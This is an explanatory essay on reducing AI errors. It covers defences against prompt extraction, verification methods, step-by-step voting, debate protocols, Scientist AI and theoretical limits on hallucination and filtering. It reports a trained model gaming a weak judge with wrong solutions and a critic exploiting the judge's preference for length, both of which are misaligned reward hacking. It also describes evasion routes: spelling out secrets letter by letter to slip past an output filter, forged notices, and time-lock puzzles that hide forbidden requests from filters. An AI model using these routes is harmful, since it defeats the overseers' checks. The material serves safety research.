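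The individual defences that relied on a model all failed within 300 rounds. Telling Gemini never to reveal credentials worked for 49 rounds. Giving the hidden instructions priority over the user's messages worked for 247 rounds, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt worked for 277. A screen on incoming messages, which combined fixed patterns with a language model, failed after 39 rounds. Short tests had made several of these defences look strong.

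The exception was an output filter, an ordinary program that withholds any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, three with the filter alone and three with all defences, so 15,000 is probably the total for each setup.

The filter works because it searches the reply for a short list of known text and ignores the attacker's message, which could be worded in endless ways. Wording that persuades Gemini to reveal a secret has no effect on the text search.

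However, the researchers measured leaks with the same kind of exact text search that the filter uses. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini had spelled out a secret letter by letter or written it in a simple code, the filter would have let it through and the study would have counted no leak. Their result therefore shows that the filter enforces its rule, but doesn't show that the secrets stayed secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They advise keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is safer than any filter.

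When the researchers combined all the defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the leaks scored too low to have included any of the three secrets. The combination was therefore more useful than the researchers imply when they say that every model-based defence eventually broke.

The shop can apply exact rules to the model's actions, which are harder to disguise. Its payment program can refuse any refund larger than the price paid and any second refund for the same item, even if a customer has led the model to approve it. But no such rule can determine whether a coat worn once indoors counts as "unused", and a customer who lies about having worn it can still get a full refund.

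### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers can also try to prove that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Kohli and colleagues describe interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range of possible results at every layer.

Suppose a tiny network has inputs x, between 0.9 and 1.1, and y, between 0.4 and 0.6. Its first layer calculates u = 2x − y, which lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and v = x + y, which lies between 1.3 and 1.7. We want to prove that the final score, u − v + 0.4, is always positive. The ranges of u and v show only that the score lies between −0.1 and 0.9, so the proof fails. But the score equals x − 2y + 0.4, which lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and is therefore always positive. The proof fails because it treats u and v as if they could vary separately, when both depend on x and y.

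Such a method is sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever it proves is true but it can't prove everything that is true. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so large networks are hard to verify. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN, a leading tool that calculates tighter bounds, can handle image networks with millions of parameters (adjustable numbers). Large language models have many billions of parameters.

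Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and p is above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The reason is that a small change to the picture barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't swing a clear vote. Since p has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, not with certainty.

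In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this method to guarantee correct labels for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against any change smaller than 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022, using networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

Even for pictures, 0.5 is a small change. A standard colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. In the sloth photograph, no pixel changed by more than 0.0078. If every value changes by that much, the overall size of the change is about 3.0, six times the guaranteed limit, but a person still can't see the difference.

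In text, the size of an edit is a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" in the shop's policy alters only one character, but the refund model should then give a different answer. The answer should stay the same if someone rewords the whole policy, even though nearly every character changes. A proof that small changes have no effect would therefore guarantee the wrong behaviour after the first edit and would not cover the second. It would also give no protection against a forged notice, which adds whole sentences to the model's input.

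## Can a method be designed whose error falls steadily with effort?

Proof checkers make it safe to retry, but only for statements in a formal language. Researchers have also designed methods meant to make errors by ordinary language models rarer as computation grows, much as each extra round of the Miller–Rabin test makes an error less likely. The mathematics behind these methods is sound as far as anyone knows, but it depends on assumptions that are often hard to check.

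### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

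The MAKER system asks the model for one move at a time. Each request contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy that determines the next move. MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other, then uses the resulting position in the next request.

To see how reliable this is, suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap right and wrong in every vote, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped version has k more wrong than right, so the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

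1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The puzzle is solved only if every step is correct, so we raise the probability that a single step is correct to the power of 1,048,575. The table shows the result for p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 99% |
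| 5 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

Under these assumptions, the error falls steadily with effort, and little effort is needed. Each additional vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, and a lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average. A task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

In the real experiment, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. With a lead of three, MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

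The method requires someone to know the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a long plan, not whether it can devise one. The steps also have to be small. If each call to a model that gets 99% of moves right had to produce 1,000 moves, MAKER would cost about 23,000 times as much by their formula, because almost no answer would get every move right.

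In a preliminary experiment, the models also did the splitting, voting on how to divide a multiplication into simpler ones. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got about 95% of six-digit problems right. It is not yet known whether models can split less orderly tasks this way.

The right answer must also be more common than any wrong one at every step. Suppose that on one of the million steps the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. The right answer then wins 23% of the time if the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time if it needs a lead of ten, so extra effort makes failure more likely. In the real run, one step took 18 votes to settle. In some of the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

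To reduce such repeated errors, MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often come from confused reasoning. Before the full run, the researchers tried 10,000 random steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. By the rule of three, as many as 0.03% of steps could still have failed twice, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle. The successful run is therefore better evidence than this trial that repeated errors were rare enough.

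The shop could use the method for part of a refund decision. The model would read the delivery date, count the days and compare them with the limit, with a vote on each step. But if a forged notice misled most of the samples, the vote would still produce the wrong answer.

### Debate and the problem of hidden flaws

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models break a problem down by arguing against each other. One defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person or a weaker model judges. The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down to one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a dispute over a large change to a program narrows to which version of a library the company runs, which the judge can look up.

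This fails if a dishonest debater can hide the flaw. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain that one of the ten claims is false. But to win, the opponent has to say which one, and that means finding a factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for such numbers.

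Prover–estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues with that subclaim in the same way, until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

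In each round, the estimator gives new probabilities for the parts of a claim, and the protocol compares the probability they imply for the claim with the estimator's earlier one. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of any difference. In the last round, the protocol instead compares the estimator's probability with the person's judgment.

In the example with the huge number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that claim's range into ten again, the estimator gives each part a 99% chance and is probably off by one point. The prover gains almost nothing from its false claim.

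Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least a certain average reward, however much computation the estimator has. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, with not too much more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to roughly this minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Dishonesty therefore lowers the prover's reward. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where the designer chooses ε. Halving ε quadruples the bound on the estimator's computation.

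The result requires that the person judge the smallest claims correctly and that an honest prover know the answers to its own subclaims. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most e, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × e, for some modest number ρ.

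For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. A proof with 100 essential steps is far less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, the proof always fails, so ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such arguments to Lean and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

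The protocol rejects a correct answer if it has no stable argument, but a false rejection is the safer kind of error. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so it doesn't meet the first condition of the Miller–Rabin test, a bound that holds for every input.

The computation may also be impractical. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, and for q = 10 this is about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the estimator another way. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error.

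### How debate has done in experiments

Experiments so far have mostly used simpler forms of debate, with mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge the solutions. Adding a critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five model pairings, compared with letting the strong model argue for its solution unopposed. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed.

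In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but a developer can easily test beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at this. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

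Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate in training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, and its only reward for correctness came from the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also acted as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards.

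The more important gain is that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is risky. But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues think that without such measures, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

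People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The table shows how often they were right.

| Judge | Method | Before | After |
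|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | A single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain for individual people is large, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. None of these three studies used the prover–estimator protocol, so they don't test whether its error falls with effort, as it should under the theorem.

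### A predictor with a single best solution

Debate relies on competition between models to keep them honest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own.

The ideal estimate is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after taking all the evidence into account. Suppose the shop extends its return period without telling its staff on one day in 1,000. If it has done so, a customer with a late return pastes in a notice about it half the time. If it hasn't, 1% of such customers paste in a forged one. When a notice appears, the probability that it is genuine is

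(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 5%

A realistic question involves too many possibilities to calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective whose single best solution is the posterior. They argue that more computation would bring the network closer to this solution, making it more accurate and safer, whereas a model trained to please people may use extra computation to find better ways to mislead them.

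*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Before training, software would rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what. For example, the predictor would learn from "a customer wrote that the return period is 90 days" and would have to work out whether the claim is true. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Before the system released an answer, a guardrail would use the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

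The paper's limit result makes two assumptions:

1. Training reaches the exact optimum, where the predictor equals the ideal posterior.
2. A guardrail based on that posterior is adequate, meaning that it keeps the risk of harm below the chosen limit.

If both assumptions are true, the predictor is safe to use behind its guardrail. This follows almost immediately, because the second assumption is that the ideal predictor would be safe. The harder question is what happens when training stops short of the optimum, as every real training run will.

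For that case, Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. A developer would still have to show that R and C are this small for a particular system.

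More computation also can't supply missing evidence. If the data leave a 30% chance that a returned coat was worn, the ideal predictor outputs 30%, and a shop that always accepts such coats is wrong 30% of the time. The safety result measures harm using the posterior's own estimates, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues also exclude prompt injection and deliberate misuse from its scope.

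Scientist AI is still mainly a design. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, and the 2026 paper lists what the software that rewrites the text must do but gives no finished algorithm for it. So no complete system exists to test whether errors fall as computation grows.

### Why some errors can't be trained away

Other theorems set lower limits on error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare how often a model generates false statements with how well it can tell true statements from false ones. The judging test is half true statements and half false ones chosen at random. They prove that

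generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − (true answers / false answers) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training data. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, it must generate a wrong date nearly 20% of the time.

The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts any date the model gives a probability above 1/364. The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model is fairly likely to generate it, and rejects the right date only if the model gives it very little probability, which leaves more for the wrong ones. A model that classifies dates poorly therefore also generates wrong dates.

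A model has little chance to learn which answers are correct for some kinds of facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Reasoning for longer can't recover a date that the model never properly learned.

A program can avoid errors by abstaining when it lacks the answer. For example, a program that looks up birthdays in a correct table and says "I don't know" when a name is missing makes no mistakes. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is large, since the program's answers no longer follow the frequencies in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for a wrong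 answer to match, such as nine points for a threshold of 90%.

A second limit applies to filters that screen prompts for harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. An attacker can quickly create such a puzzle and hide a forbidden request inside it. A filter with less computing time than the model can't read the request, but the model can solve the puzzle and carry out the request.

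The proof relies on the assumption that such puzzles are hard, and most cryptography relies on similar assumptions. It shows that vulnerable models exist, but not that every current chatbot is vulnerable. Still, the danger is realistic, because developers want filters to use much less computing power than the models they protect.

A developer can avoid this limit by giving the filter as much computing time as the model, but this costs much more to run. The check can also use signals from inside the model, which may reveal the request once the model has decoded it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't depend on external filters alone.
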